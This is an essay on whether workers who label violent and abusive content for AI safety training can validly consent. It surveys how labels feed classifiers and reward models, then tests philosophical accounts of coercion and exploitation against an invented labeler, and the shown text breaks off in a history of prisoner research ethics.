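# Consent and coercion among the workers who label harmful content for AI safety

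## What harmful-content labelers do and what consent requires

AI developers pay people, called labelers, to sort, compare and write the examples from which their models learn. Some of those examples are violent, sexual or hateful, because a system built to recognize a death threat, or to refuse to write one, has to learn from examples of such threats. This distressing part of the job is called harmful-content labeling. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, cite a World Bank estimate of 150 to 430 million data workers worldwide, but that figure covers all data work and doesn't show how many people handle harmful material. Many data workers live in poor countries. Others are, or could be, prisoners, refugees, students on compulsory placements or migrants who cannot easily leave. Their situation raises the questions of whether they can validly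 consent to this work and whether the pressure they are under distorts the judgments that models learn from them.

### From the labeler's screen to the model

Suppose a man writes to his former wife, describing how he will strangle her the next time she leaves the house. The message appears on a labeler's screen beside a list of categories (violence, sexual content, hate, self-harm) and instructions for telling a real threat from a quotation or a song lyric. The labeler reads it, ticks "violence", and the next message appears. Often two more people label the same message, and the majority decides the final label. The message and its label become one of many thousands of rows in a dataset.

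A safety classifier is a model that learns from such rows. It gives each text a number, roughly the probability that the text belongs to a forbidden category. These numbers are useless at first, so a training program repeatedly compares them with the labelers' verdicts and slightly adjusts the classifier's internal settings to narrow the gap. By the end of training, the classifier gives high numbers to threats that no labeler has read. The developer then chooses a cut-off and places the classifier between the public and the chat model.

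The response to content above the cut-off varies. In June 2026, Anthropic described one arrangement in the system card, or safety report, that it published with its model Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers one of the new classifiers goes to a different Claude model, and the user gets a notice. For programmers who connect to the model directly, the system blocks the request by default. Those classifiers cover subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, but a developer could use the same responses with a classifier for violent text.

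Labelers also compare answers. Say the same man asks a chatbot how to find out where his former wife now lives. One answer lists people-search sites and explains how to track a phone. In the other, the chatbot declines and suggests that he go through a lawyer if he needs to reach her about the children. The labeler picks the second. The developer uses a large number of such choices to train a reward model, which takes in a request and an answer and outputs a score. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers labelers preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The chat model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the labelers, and further training shifts the chat model toward answers that score well.

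This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer from the campaign group Privacy International, places it after the model has learned first from raw text and then from examples that people have labeled. One person's judgment about what to tell a possible stalker can therefore affect replies to users that person will never meet.

Labelers also write attacks, which the industry calls red teaming. They compose messages meant to trick a model into producing something its developer forbids, for instance by recasting the strangling threat as a scene from a novel. When a trick works, the exchange can be used to test later models or as training material. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a Stanford student project on data work, which suggested that red teaming may give workers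 more agency than content moderation does. That is plausible in the sense that red teamers choose their words, but someone who spends a day inventing persuasive requests for torture instructions has to dwell on the subject, while a person sorting messages can click past it.

### Who decides what labelers know beforehand

Labelers often don't deal directly with the AI developer. The developer may buy labels from an outsourcing firm that hires labelers or from an online platform that pays them per task. This can make it hard for labelers to know whom they are working for. A 2023 investigation by The Verge, cited by Privacy International, found that labelers in Kenya did not know that Remotasks, the platform they worked on, belonged to the data company Scale AI, a supplier to OpenAI and Meta. Some did not know what their labels were for, and the projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst".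 Kenyan labelers have also been campaigning against their non-disclosure agreements, according to 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*. Such agreements make it harder for labelers to warn others about the work. Du and Okolo add that some companies escape accountability because it is unclear which firm in the supply chain is responsible for working conditions.

Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) use the term "task designer" for the person who writes a task's title, instructions and warning, if it has one. In *Locating Risk*, they argue that designers decide what to disclose largely by their own judgment, with few shared standards. The paper opens with a composite scene based on known risks rather than a single recorded case. A worker accepts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations", finds messages to a suicide crisis line, and afterwards cannot sleep for days. The title was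 accurate but didn't tell the worker that the conversations would be about suicide.

Platforms can make task designers less likely to omit a warning. Prolific, which many academics use, asks designers whether a study contains disturbing material. Qian and colleagues interviewed a designer who hinted at the content of a task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk by entering "toxicity" in a keyword field. AI developers can also set conditions for the platforms they use. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic commits to using only platforms that follow its "crowd worker wellness standards". But it sets out the details in procurement contracts, so readers of the card cannot tell whether anyone must warn labelers about the content beforehand.

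### Where human judgment still enters training in 2026

Models now do much of what labelers used to do. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists safety as one purpose for which other models may generate training examples. Attacker models also wrote all the jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, for one set of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had held back from producing training data.

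People are still part of the process. OpenAI still tests its model on requests from human red-teamers. It also reports in the training summary that "our vendors create data", but its example is of experienced professionals producing office work, which is quite different from labeling threats. Google (2026) lists "human-preference data" in the July training summary for its Gemini models, and the same wording appears in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, mentions preference data without specifying whether people or models expressed the preferences. Anthropic's September system card is clearer and states that workers on data platforms do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". These correspond closely to comparing answers, classifying content and writing attacks.

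Outsiders cannot tell how large the human share is. Neither OpenAI's training summary nor Anthropic's gives a figure. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades developers on openness, gave Google no credit for disclosing how it acquires data, including whether people annotate it.

Academic datasets show more closely how people and machines divide the work. The filter in *ShieldCLIP* (2026) learned to recognize harmful images and captions from labels assigned by software. Twenty people then checked 1,000 generated image-caption pairs. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Each person judged about 150 pairs on average, and by design about three quarters of the pairs had an unsafe caption, an unsafe image or both. The human verdict matched the automatic label on 86% of captions and 81% of images. For *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), another image-text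 dataset, people inspected samples at several stages of construction. They also judged which of two items was riskier, since placing a single item on a five-level scale is difficult.

In arrangements like these, fewer people judge content, and each judgment matters more. Machine labels are checked against the human majority, so if the checkers share a bias, machine labels with the same bias will look accurate. Qian and colleagues observe that as software takes over routine annotation, more of the remaining human work involves complex and sensitive content. Distress may therefore not fall as much as the number of human labels does.

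### What makes consent valid

Valid consent is agreement that makes it permissible to do to someone what would otherwise wrong them. For example, showing someone hundreds of pictures of suicides would ordinarily wrong them, but it may not if they have agreed to review the pictures. Agreement has this effect only if the person had the relevant information and the capacity to weigh it, and chose voluntarily.

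Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, did not receive the information that consent requires. In 2024 a recruiter approached Sawyer about a job as a "writing analyst", according to a Guardian report that the sociologist Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. The work turned out to be rating the output of Google's AI, some of it distressing. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* recounts that Sawyer received no warning and no consent form, and that neither the job title nor the description mentioned content moderation. Accepting the job was therefore not consent to this work. Such a failure can occur even when workers are neither poor nor confined.

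A thirteen-year-old who labels violent videos through an older brother's account may lack the capacity to consent. The child may read every word of the warning and want the money, but still be unable to judge the harm that months of such videos might do.

If a labor broker takes a migrant's passport and will return it only after six months of labeling, the migrant's agreement to do the work is not voluntary. Even if the migrant is a competent adult who knows exactly what the videos contain, the agreement is not valid consent, because the broker forced it.

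Actual cases are seldom so clean. Zach Robertson, the computer science student who started the Stanford project, reported that some annotators live mainly on this work and often feel unable to turn down a distressing task, since it may be the best-paid one on offer. Nobody has threatened them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a choice is voluntary, and part of the disagreement concerns which of three wrongs, if any, has taken place:

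- Coercion, on the standard account, is getting agreement by threatening to make someone worse off than a baseline if they refuse, the baseline being the situation against which a proposal counts as a threat or an offer.
- Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it leads someone to misjudge or ignore a serious risk.
- Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen even when both sides gain and both agree.

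A broker who holds a labeler's passport is coercing them. A bonus so large that a labeler with a history of trauma skips over the warning is an undue inducement. Low pay for someone with no better offer might be exploitation without being coercion or undue inducement. Pay varies widely. Stanford HAI quotes Robertson, who was surprised to earn $100 an hour writing reasoning questions for OpenAI after reading that contractors elsewhere earned $1 to $2. The Nation (2025) cites a similar figure, under $2 an hour, for Kenyan contractors who identified violent and abusive content for OpenAI.

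### The very poor, prisoners and other captive workers

A very poor labeler can quit in the sense that nobody will stop them, but quitting is hard because they have no other way to pay for food or rent. Philosophers disagree about the case because the employer did not necessarily create this situation, and the job may well improve it.

Prisoners cannot leave the institution that offers them work, and it also controls their cells, visits and privileges, and in some systems influences their release dates. Even if the prison sincerely assures them that refusing carries no penalty, it still has the power to penalize them. Prisoners could realistically be asked to label harmful content, since prisons in Finland have had inmates label data for AI.

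A captive worker is anyone who cannot easily leave the work or the place because of confinement, legal status, debt or institutional compulsion. Prisoners are the clearest example. Others include refugees without permission to take a different job, students whose school requires a placement to graduate, and migrants whose visa or debt ties them to one employer. Many captive workers are also very poor, but poverty and captivity call for different remedies. Better pay helps a labeler whose alternatives are bad, but it does not get back a confiscated passport.

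### Why consent and data quality can come apart

The migrant without a passport has not validly consented to the work, but may still correctly label the strangling message a threat, just as a well-paid volunteer would. A salaried, fully briefed employee can validly consent and still produce bad labels, by clicking through the afternoon's queue half asleep or by faithfully following an instruction that wrongly counts every slur as hate speech, even where members of a group use the word among themselves. Accurate data therefore does not prove that a developer treated its labelers properly, nor does a lack of valid consent prove that the model learned anything false.

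The two failures could still share a cause. A labeler who fears losing access to paid tasks may give the answer that the reviewer seems to want. Only evidence can show whether, and how often, this happens. Its effect on the labels depends largely on whether labelers err independently. If three people each independently mislabel one message in ten, the majority is wrong on about 2.8% of messages. If the same fear leads all three to make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, no better than a single labeler. Averaging does not remove this kind of shared bias. There is little room for it in labeling an explicit death threat, but much more in choosing between two answers to a man looking for his former wife, because that choice rests on what the labeler thinks a decent reply would be.

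## Philosophical accounts of coercion, desperation and exploitation

A single case makes it easiest to compare philosophers' accounts of whether someone without a decent alternative can accept a job voluntarily. Esther, an invented labeler, is 24 and has a small son. She washes clothes for $3 a working day. Food and rent come to $6, so she skips meals and owes her landlord money. An outsourcing firm offers her $8 a day to sort messages describing killings, rapes and the abuse of children. The recruiter shows her real examples, she understands what the work may do to her, and she can quit on any day without penalty. Nobody else is hiring. The firm did nothing to make her poor and has no duty to give her a job. Esther accepts, though she would have refused if washing clothes paid $6.

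### Threats, offers and baselines

Robert Nozick, an American political philosopher, started the modern debate with his 1969 article "Coercion". On his account, as summarized by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person coerces another out of an action by credibly announcing a consequence that makes the action less attractive, provided that the other person then holds back partly to avoid that consequence. A robber does this to someone who would otherwise keep her wallet. But a travel agent also makes keeping one's money less attractive by giving tickets only to customers who pay.

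Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing the result of refusing with a baseline, which is how things would otherwise have gone. People who keep their wallets don't normally get hurt, so refusing the robber leaves the victim below the baseline, and the robber has made a threat. Refusing the travel agent leaves the customer without a holiday, which is where she started, so the agent has made an offer. If Esther refuses the firm, she goes on earning $3, so by this test the firm has also made her an offer.

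The difficulty is deciding how things would "otherwise" have gone. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, since refusing brings only the usual beating, but it is a threat compared with what morally ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave or own him. Nozick chose between these baselines by asking which one the person receiving the proposal would prefer. The slave would prefer a life without beatings, so the proposal is a threat.

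A person's preference can also make the usual course of events the baseline. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, recounts Nozick's case of a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 and now demands an unpleasant task as well. If, morally, the dealer should supply no drug at all, the addict loses nothing by refusing, relative to the moral baseline. But the addict prefers the usual sale, and relative to that baseline the dealer's demand is a threat. Preference can't always set the baseline, however, because then a worker who would prefer full pay for doing nothing could call any warning about shirking coercive.

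A moral baseline doesn't turn Esther's job offer into a threat just because nobody should have to skip meals. In *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (2019), Millum and Garnett considered researchers who pay very poor volunteers. A government, or the world at large, may be violating the volunteers' rights by leaving them poor. But if the researchers have no specific duty to relieve that poverty, they withhold nothing they owe by paying only those who enroll. Likewise, somebody may owe Esther the missing $3 a day, but the firm does not. The answer could differ if her own government ran the labeling project, since governments may have duties to their populations that private companies lack.

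### Wertheimer's two requirements

Alan Wertheimer gave the most influential moral account of coercion in his 1987 book *Coercion*. He argued that a proposal is coercive only if it is wrongful, usually because it threatens to violate the other person's rights, and that person has no reasonable alternative to giving in. An armed robber's proposal meets both requirements. A surgeon who tells a man with appendicitis that he will probably die without an operation also leaves him no reasonable alternative, but she doesn't propose to violate his rights. As Millum and Garnett point out, charging him a fee wouldn't violate them either, provided that he has no right to free surgery. Like the patient, Esther has no reasonable alternative, because she is hungry, but the firm isn't proposing to wrong her, so it does not coerce her.

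*Payment in challenge studies* (2020), which defends substantial payment for volunteers in infection experiments, applies Wertheimer's test and concludes that payment could hardly ever coerce, partly because an offer of money does not remove the reasonable alternative of declining. That is true for many volunteers, but Esther had no reasonable alternative even before the recruiter arrived. In her case, the conclusion that the offer does not coerce depends entirely on the fact that the firm threatens no wrong.

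There is also no exact point at which an alternative becomes unreasonable. Zimmerman expresses a similar idea as an inequality. Let u stand for how good an outcome is for the person facing the proposal. The proposal coerces her only if

u(comply and avoid the penalty) − u(refuse and suffer it) ≥ n,

where n is some considerable amount. "Your money or your life" is far above n, and a threat to tie someone's shoelaces together is far below it. Zimmerman admits to having no clear intuition about a man who demands $199 and will otherwise throw ink on a $200 blazer. For Esther, the comparison is between $8 with a day of violent messages and $3 with an empty stomach. The gap is probably large, but its size depends on how badly the messages affect her.

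Critics object more strongly to the moral part of these accounts. Nozick later described a worker, Z, who must work or starve because everyone else has taken the better positions. He held that Z works voluntarily as long as all the others acted voluntarily and within their rights. Zimmerman replied that we would then have to decide whether capitalism is just before asking whether it coerces anyone, and that by then few people would care about the answer. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out that Nozick's view also has the strange implication that nobody forces a justly convicted criminal to stay in prison.

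Non-moral accounts instead define coercion without mentioning right and wrong. On these accounts, a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman, though legitimately, which is closer to how people normally speak. But Kiener notes in *Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry that compares the two approaches, that defenders of non-moral accounts often admit they cannot directly explain when coercion invalidates consent. To explain it, they may have to bring back a moral judgment about the proposal, or at least a judgment about how bad the alternatives were. The moral accounts are therefore more useful for assessing a labeler's consent, even though they fit the everyday meaning of "coercion" less well.

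### Work offers that leave no real choice

Zimmerman wanted to explain how a wage offer could be coercive without first deciding who had wronged whom. He imagined two factories on an island, both with terrible jobs. The owner of one kidnaps a man from the mainland, leaves him on the beach, and returns the next day to offer him a job when his only alternative is starvation. The owner of the other had no part in the kidnapping, but sees the man's plight and offers him the same terms first. Both proposals are offers because the man would rather take either job than starve, and both owners exploit him. Zimmerman argues that only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper keeps him from the better jobs on the mainland.

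Zimmerman derives two conditions from such cases. An offer is coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer another feasible situation to her present one, and if the person making the offer actively prevents her from being in it. Merely failing to help her reach it is not enough. A trader who buys up all the penicillin and then charges an infected customer an outrageous price coerces the customer. If an accident destroys everyone else's supply and the trader charges the same price, he only exploits the customer.

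Esther's firm resembles the factory owner who found the man on the beach, because it did not cause her desperation. On Zimmerman's account, the industry as a whole could still be coercing her. Suppose a hundred outsourcing firms pay the same $8 and have together broken a union or lobbied against a minimum wage. If one firm withdrew its offer, Esther would face the same choice elsewhere, so by that comparison no single firm coerces her. But she might be much better off if the whole practice of hiring on these terms disappeared. Zimmerman thinks this broader comparison is legitimate, but he leaves it to economists and historians to find out whether better alternatives are feasible and whether employers prevent them.

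The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that part of this disagreement may be about words. One can say that the kidnapping was coercive and that the job offer then exploited its result. This keeps the link between coercion and threats while still condemning the kidnapper for both the kidnapping and the offer.

In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), Cohen considered the freedom of workers as a group. He imagined ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them could, with effort, open the door, but it will let out only one person before it locks for good. Each is free to leave because none of the others is trying to, but they are not free to leave together. Cohen thought British workers were in a similar position. Some saved enough to open a shop, but there was room for them only because most others didn't try.

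Suppose one market stall is vacant in Esther's neighborhood, with a deposit of $500. After food and rent she will have $2 left from each day's labeling, so she could pay the deposit after 250 working days. Any of her two hundred colleagues could do the same. If one of them succeeds, the firm can truthfully say that labelers are free to move on, but the other two hundred people will still be labeling. One success is therefore weak evidence that everyone had a way out. Cohen's argument doesn't show that Esther's agreement was invalid, because it is about freedom rather than consent. The stall also doesn't help her on the day she accepts the job, when she has no savings.

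In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz considered what people need in order to direct their own lives. He described a man trapped permanently in a pit, who has enough food but can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later, or whether to scratch his ear. He also described a woman alone on an island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her decisions matter enormously, but she can think only about escaping it. Raz argued that neither has adequate options, because an autonomous person needs a variety of choices, some trivial and some important, and the need to stay alive must not dominate most of them.

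Before the firm arrives, Esther is a little like Raz's hunted woman, except that she faces rent and hunger instead of an animal. The job improves her options, even though she had little choice about taking it. Raz was describing the conditions of a whole life, so his account gives a reason to worry about Esther's autonomy but doesn't settle whether the firm may rely on her agreement.

In *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), Serena Olsaretti argues that an individual choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. In one of her examples, a woman is free to leave a desert city but stays because she would die on the way, so her choice to stay is not voluntary. Another woman lives behind an electric fence in a city that has everything she wants. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she has no wish to go. Kiener explains that whether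 an alternative is acceptable depends on an objective list of needs, rather than on what the person happens to dislike.

Esther's choice is not voluntary on this account. She takes the job because washing clothes does not earn enough to feed her family, and she would refuse it if it did. A colleague with equally bad alternatives might take the same job voluntarily, for instance because she wants to help keep children safe and would take it even if she had another income. Employers would find this test hard to apply, because a worker's motive is harder to see than her alternatives.

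### How payment can coerce without voiding consent

In Millum and Garnett's main example, a company wants to test a blood-pressure drug in a place where most people live on less than a dollar a day. It offers $100 to anyone who completes the trial. The chair of the local ethics committee calls this coercive and wants the company to pay much less. Most philosophers would answer that a payment is an offer and therefore cannot coerce. Millum and Garnett think both sides are partly right. They agree with the philosophers about the kind of coercion that undermines consent, for which they accept Wertheimer's analysis. But they argue that the payment may involve another harm, which they call coercion as subjection.

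A person suffers this harm when she has to serve someone else's purposes to avoid something unacceptable. Esther takes the job because she sees no other way to avoid going hungry. The firm gets her to take it by making an offer that turns labeling into her only way out. The firm wants labels it can sell, a purpose that doesn't motivate her at all. If she and the firm wanted the same thing, she would not be subject to an alien will. Someone who accepts desperately needed money from a friend who only wants to help is not subject to one either, although she too can hardly refuse.

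A large payment can therefore be harmless in this respect when a small one is not. Millum and Garnett discuss a study that pays volunteers, mostly college students, $5,000 to catch influenza in a hospital. Without the money, the students might have to borrow more or take a dull job, but few would find that unacceptable. The villagers who receive $100, by contrast, may have nothing else.

This also means that the ethics committee has chosen the wrong remedy. The pressure comes from how bad the alternative is, which cutting the payment doesn't change. If the firm reduced Esther's wage from $8 to $7, it would have just as much control over her, and she would earn a dollar less. Raising the wage to $20 would at least compensate her. Millum and Garnett also suggest recruiting people who have acceptable alternatives or share the project's goals, but they recognize that this may keep the money from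 those who need it most.

Danielle Wenner objects that this allows the rich to dominate the weak as long as they pay well. Millum and Garnett (2020), in *Response to Open Peer Commentaries*, answer that unjust poverty should end, but that researchers still have to decide what to do in the meantime. They also say their account fits the sociologist Jill Fisher's idea of structural coercion. According to *The ‘empty choice’* (2015), a study of medical research in Africa, that idea covers pressure from poverty itself, with no threat attached to the research. People may join a study to reduce that pressure. Structural coercion describes Esther's position well, but it does not identify anything the firm in particular must stop doing.

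### Could the poor consent to surgery?

If desperation makes consent invalid, a man with appendicitis cannot validly agree to an operation, because his only alternative is death. Nor could Esther validly agree to rent a room, or to wash clothes or do any other job that kept her from hunger. A principle meant to protect poor people would invalidate the agreements they most need. Anyone who thinks poverty can make consent involuntary has to answer this objection.

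One answer is that pressure invalidates consent only when it comes from another person's wrongdoing. No one has wronged a patient who gets appendicitis, and the surgeon only offers a way out, so the patient's consent is valid. Esther's is valid for the same reason. But agreements can also be invalid for other reasons. Zimmerman considers a passerby who finds a man drowning and will perform an easy rescue only in return for the man's life savings. The passerby hasn't coerced the drowning man, on Zimmerman's account, but the promise is probably void because the terms are so exploitative. So even if the firm did nothing to cause Esther's need, it can't necessarily hold her to whatever terms she accepts.

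Another answer is that consent can be valid in imperfect circumstances. In their reply to critics, Millum and Garnett observe that people make most decisions with incomplete information, limited options or outside influence, so valid consent would be virtually impossible if it required perfect autonomy. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* (2022) defends a similar position for patients who accept a trial's conditions only because no treatment exists for their illness. It argues that nearly every agreement comes with conditions, and that people can choose voluntarily in circumstances they would never have wanted. This reasoning defeats the claim that desperation always invalidates consent, but doesn't settle how much desperation would.

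A defender of Olsaretti could instead say that the patient's choice is not voluntary, but that the surgeon may still operate because the patient wants the operation and it serves his interests. Olsaretti's definition alone doesn't imply that every involuntary agreement is worthless. She was arguing against the libertarian claim that people's choices make market outcomes just. But the defender must then either use a weaker standard of voluntariness for consent or say that something besides consent justifies the surgery.

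The surgery also differs from Esther's job in that the operation itself cures the appendicitis, whereas reading about murders relieves her hunger only through the wage. But an example from Millum and Garnett suggests that an agreement made under desperate need can be acceptable even when the activity itself does not help the person. In their example, researchers give life-saving HIV drugs to patients who could not otherwise get them, and in return collect samples and data for a project in which many of the patients have no interest. The patients serve someone else's purpose because they would probably die without the drugs, yet the study seems plainly permissible.

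The patients receive an enormous benefit for a light burden, whereas Esther receives $2 a day beyond food and rent for work that may give her nightmares. If desperate people can give valid consent, as the surgery and HIV cases suggest, the terms matter more, because people in Esther's position will agree to very bad ones.

### Exploitation that benefits both sides

An AI developer pays the outsourcing firm $40 for each day of Esther's labels. Supervision, equipment and the office cost the firm $12, so it could pay her up to $28 without losing money. She would accept as little as $6. The two sides therefore have $22 of gain to divide. At a wage of $8, Esther gets $2 of it and the firm gets $20. Both are better off than they would be without the deal, and both agreed to it.

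Wertheimer argued that such a deal can still be exploitative. On his account, one person exploits another by taking advantage of her vulnerability to gain an unfair share of the benefits. A fair share is hard to define, and Wertheimer proposed comparing the terms with those of an idealized competitive market. If many firms were competing for a few labelers, they would bid Esther's wage up toward $28. The firm paying her $8 would be profiting from her lack of alternatives.

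But competition could also push wages down. If thousands of people as poor as Esther wanted a few labeling jobs, they would underbid one another until the wage approached $6. By Wertheimer's standard, $8 might then be more than fair. Those who still find it exploitative need another standard. Dividing the gain equally would give Esther $17. A standard based on need would require enough to live decently, including the cost of recovering from the work. These standards can lead to very different fair wages even when everyone agrees on the facts of the deal.

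Exploitation differs from subjection. If the firm paid Esther $25, it could hardly be taking an unfair share, but she would still be labeling because hunger left her no choice. Conversely, a firm might underpay a labeler who had been misled by a salary comparison but could live comfortably without the job. She could complain that her pay was unfair, but not that she had been at the firm's mercy.

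### Whether a bad job can be worse than no job

If the firm had stayed out of Esther's city, she would still be earning $3, and few people would have blamed the firm. It therefore seems odd to condemn it for paying her $8. This reasoning rests on what philosophers call the nonworseness claim, which holds that a transaction cannot be morally worse than no transaction if it benefits both sides, both consent to it and it harms nobody else.

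Matt Zwolinski used related reasoning to defend sweatshop employment in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007). He argued that workers' choice to accept such jobs deserves respect as an exercise of autonomy and is evidence of what they prefer, since they know their own circumstances better than distant consumers or lawmakers do. Both considerations count against bans and boycotts that would destroy the jobs. He held that the case against removing the option stands even if poverty forced the choice. For example, a robbery victim hands over her wallet under duress, but a bystander who stopped her would only put her life in danger.

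This is a strong argument against shutting the firm down, but a weaker one against making it pay more. At $17 a day the firm would still gain $11 from employing Esther, so a legal minimum at that level might just raise her wage. It might also send the firm to another city where people accept $8, and Esther would go back to washing clothes. Which of these would happen is an economic question that her willingness to work for $8 does not settle.

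Joe Horton's *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) challenges the nonworseness claim itself. A building is about to collapse on two children, and you can save one or both of them only by letting it crush your arms. You may refuse. But if you do make the sacrifice, and could save both children without further injury, it would be wrong to save only one. So an act can be wrong even though it does more good than doing nothing, which would have been permissible.

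This reasoning applies less neatly to wages, because each extra dollar for Esther costs the firm a dollar, but it applies well to improvements that cost almost nothing, such as blurring images or letting her skip a message about a child of her son's age. Millum and Garnett give a comparable example from research, in which a scientist adds a risky liver biopsy to a study on the slim chance of finding something interesting. The participants could still benefit overall, but the biopsy would be wrong because it served no sufficient purpose. Similarly, a firm cannot excuse exposing Esther to pointless distress by pointing out that washing clothes was worse.

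Jeremy Snyder defends a more demanding reply in *Needs Exploitation* (2008). He argues that everyone has a general duty to help people in need but can largely choose whom to help and how. An employer acquires a more specific duty to ensure that a worker can meet her basic needs, because the job takes up most of her day and she depends on it for a living. The firm therefore owes Esther more as an employee than it did when she was a stranger. This explains why it might do nothing wrong by not hiring her, yet might wrong her by hiring her on bad terms. However, the duty also gives a cautious firm a reason to hire nobody, which would not help Esther.

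Sometimes the nonworseness claim doesn't apply. If Esther's low wage lets the firm drive out a competitor that paid its labelers $15, the deal has harmed other people. And if a labeler never learned what she would be reading, the condition that both sides consent isn't met.

### Changing one fact at a time

Now suppose that Esther did have an alternative. A call center was about to hire her for $7 a day to answer questions about electricity bills, but the outsourcing firm bought it and closed it to recruit its staff. The firm then offers her the labeling job at $8. The offer is coercive by Zimmerman's conditions, because Esther would strongly have preferred the call center and the firm is the reason she can't work there. It probably isn't coercive by Wertheimer's, because owners are ordinarily allowed to close their businesses. He could reach a different verdict if the firm had burned the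 call center down, because it would then owe Esther compensation, and it would be wrongful to offer her only labeling work instead. Olsaretti's verdict is the same either way, since Esther's alternatives are equally bad no matter who made them so.

In the next variation, the facts are as in the original case, except that Esther is in prison, where she gets meals and a bed. An officer tells her that she will lose her weekly phone call with her son if she refuses to label. This is a threat relative to her usual week, and also relative to a moral baseline if she has a right to the call. Even if the prison is allowed to withdraw calls for good reasons, it might wrong her by making them depend on labeling. Kiener describes a similar view of blackmail, on which it is legitimate to report a crime but not to use the prospect of reporting it to make someone join a clinical trial. For the threat to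 be coercive, Wertheimer would also require that Esther have no reasonable alternative to labeling, which is plausible if the call is her only contact with her son.

If the officer instead promises an extra call, the proposal looks like an offer. On Zimmerman's account it might still be coercive, since the prison prevents Esther from phoning whenever she likes. But the prison did not lock her up to obtain labels, and he is unsure how much such intentions matter. He compares two prosecutors who offer plea bargains. One brings a serious charge because he can prove it, and thinks of a bargain only later. The other brings a weak charge to frighten the defendant into a bargain. Only the second prosecutor's offer seems coercive to him. Kiener adds that confinement under the control of guards may make inmates feel unable to refuse any request.

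In a final variation, Esther is back in her city and only what she knows is different. The firm advertises the job as "text sorting", and she learns what the texts contain on her first morning, after signing. She can still quit without penalty. The firm has made no threat, so it hasn't coerced her on Nozick's, Wertheimer's or Zimmerman's account. But her consent to reading the first message is invalid because she lacked the information she needed. If she returns the next day knowing what to expect, her new choice resembles the one in the original case, unless her laundry customers have since found someone else. In that case, she has lost her alternative because the firm didn't tell her what the job involved.

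The table gives each account's verdict on these cases. For the prisoner, it assumes that the officer threatens to take away the existing call.

| Account | Original case | Firm closed the call center | Prisoner loses her call | Content revealed after signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick, usual baseline | Offer | Offer if the baseline starts after the closure | Threat | Offer |
| Nozick, moral baseline | Offer | Threat only if the firm owes her redress | Threat if removing the call wrongs her | No threat, though the firm misled her |
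| Wertheimer | No coercion | Coercion only if the firm owes her redress | Coercion if removal is wrongful and she cannot reasonably refuse | No coercion |
| Zimmerman | No coercion | Coercion | Coercion if the loss is serious enough | No coercion |
| Cohen | Each labeler can leave, but not all | Same, with one exit fewer | She cannot leave the prison | Same as the original case |
| Raz | Inadequate options | Inadequate options, partly the firm's doing | Inadequate options | Inadequate options |
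| Olsaretti | Not voluntary | Not voluntary | Not voluntary if contact with her son is a basic need | Not voluntary |
| Millum and Garnett, subjection | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she finds the loss unacceptable | Yes |
| Exploitation | Depends on the standard of a fair wage | Stronger case, since the firm created her weakness | Depends on her pay and the use of her confinement | Depends on the standard of a fair wage |
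| Information needed for consent | Present | Present | Present | Missing on the first day |

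## Research-ethics rules and whether they cover labelers

Medical researchers had to decide whether prisoners can freely agree to something unpleasant long before AI developers faced the question. After several scandals, US regulators wrote detailed rules. Those rules would prevent most harmful-content labeling in prisons, but they usually don't apply because labelers seldom count as research subjects.

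### The abuses behind the rules

The Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for experiments on people, came out of the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration-camp prisoners. It required subjects to be "so situated as to be able to exercise free power of choice". The Code did not expressly forbid research on ordinary convicts, and American researchers kept experimenting on them.

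The trials had also drawn attention to a study at Stateville Penitentiary in Illinois, where researchers gave prisoners malaria to test treatments for soldiers. McDermott (2013), in *Coercion in Research*, recounts that the researchers asked for 200 volunteers in 1944 and 487 men came forward. The consent forms mentioned no risks, though one inmate reported that the researchers explained them aloud, including the risk of death. The governor later guaranteed participants a parole review, and on average they left prison two years earlier than other inmates. In an older Mississippi study, prisoners agreed to a diet meant to give them the disease pellagra in return for a full pardon. Some suffered so badly that they were willing to give up the pardon to stop.

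Demand for prisoners as research subjects grew after 1962, when US drug regulators began to require safety tests on healthy people. At Holmesburg Prison in Pennsylvania, the dermatologist Albert Kligman remembered seeing "acres of skin" on his first visit. Inmates there tested cosmetics, and researchers exposed some to pathogens without consent in company-sponsored skin experiments, according to *Ethics of health research with prisoners in Canada* (Silva, Matheson and Lavery, 2017). In an Alabama prison, 28% of the men in one doctor's drug and blood-plasma studies caught viral hepatitis, compared with 1% of the other prisoners.

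From 1932, the US Public Health Service followed 399 Black men with syphilis in Alabama, none of them prisoners. It told them only that they had "bad blood" and withheld penicillin once it became the standard treatment. The press exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, and Congress responded in 1974 by creating a National Commission to propose rules for research on human subjects.

### What the National Commission concluded

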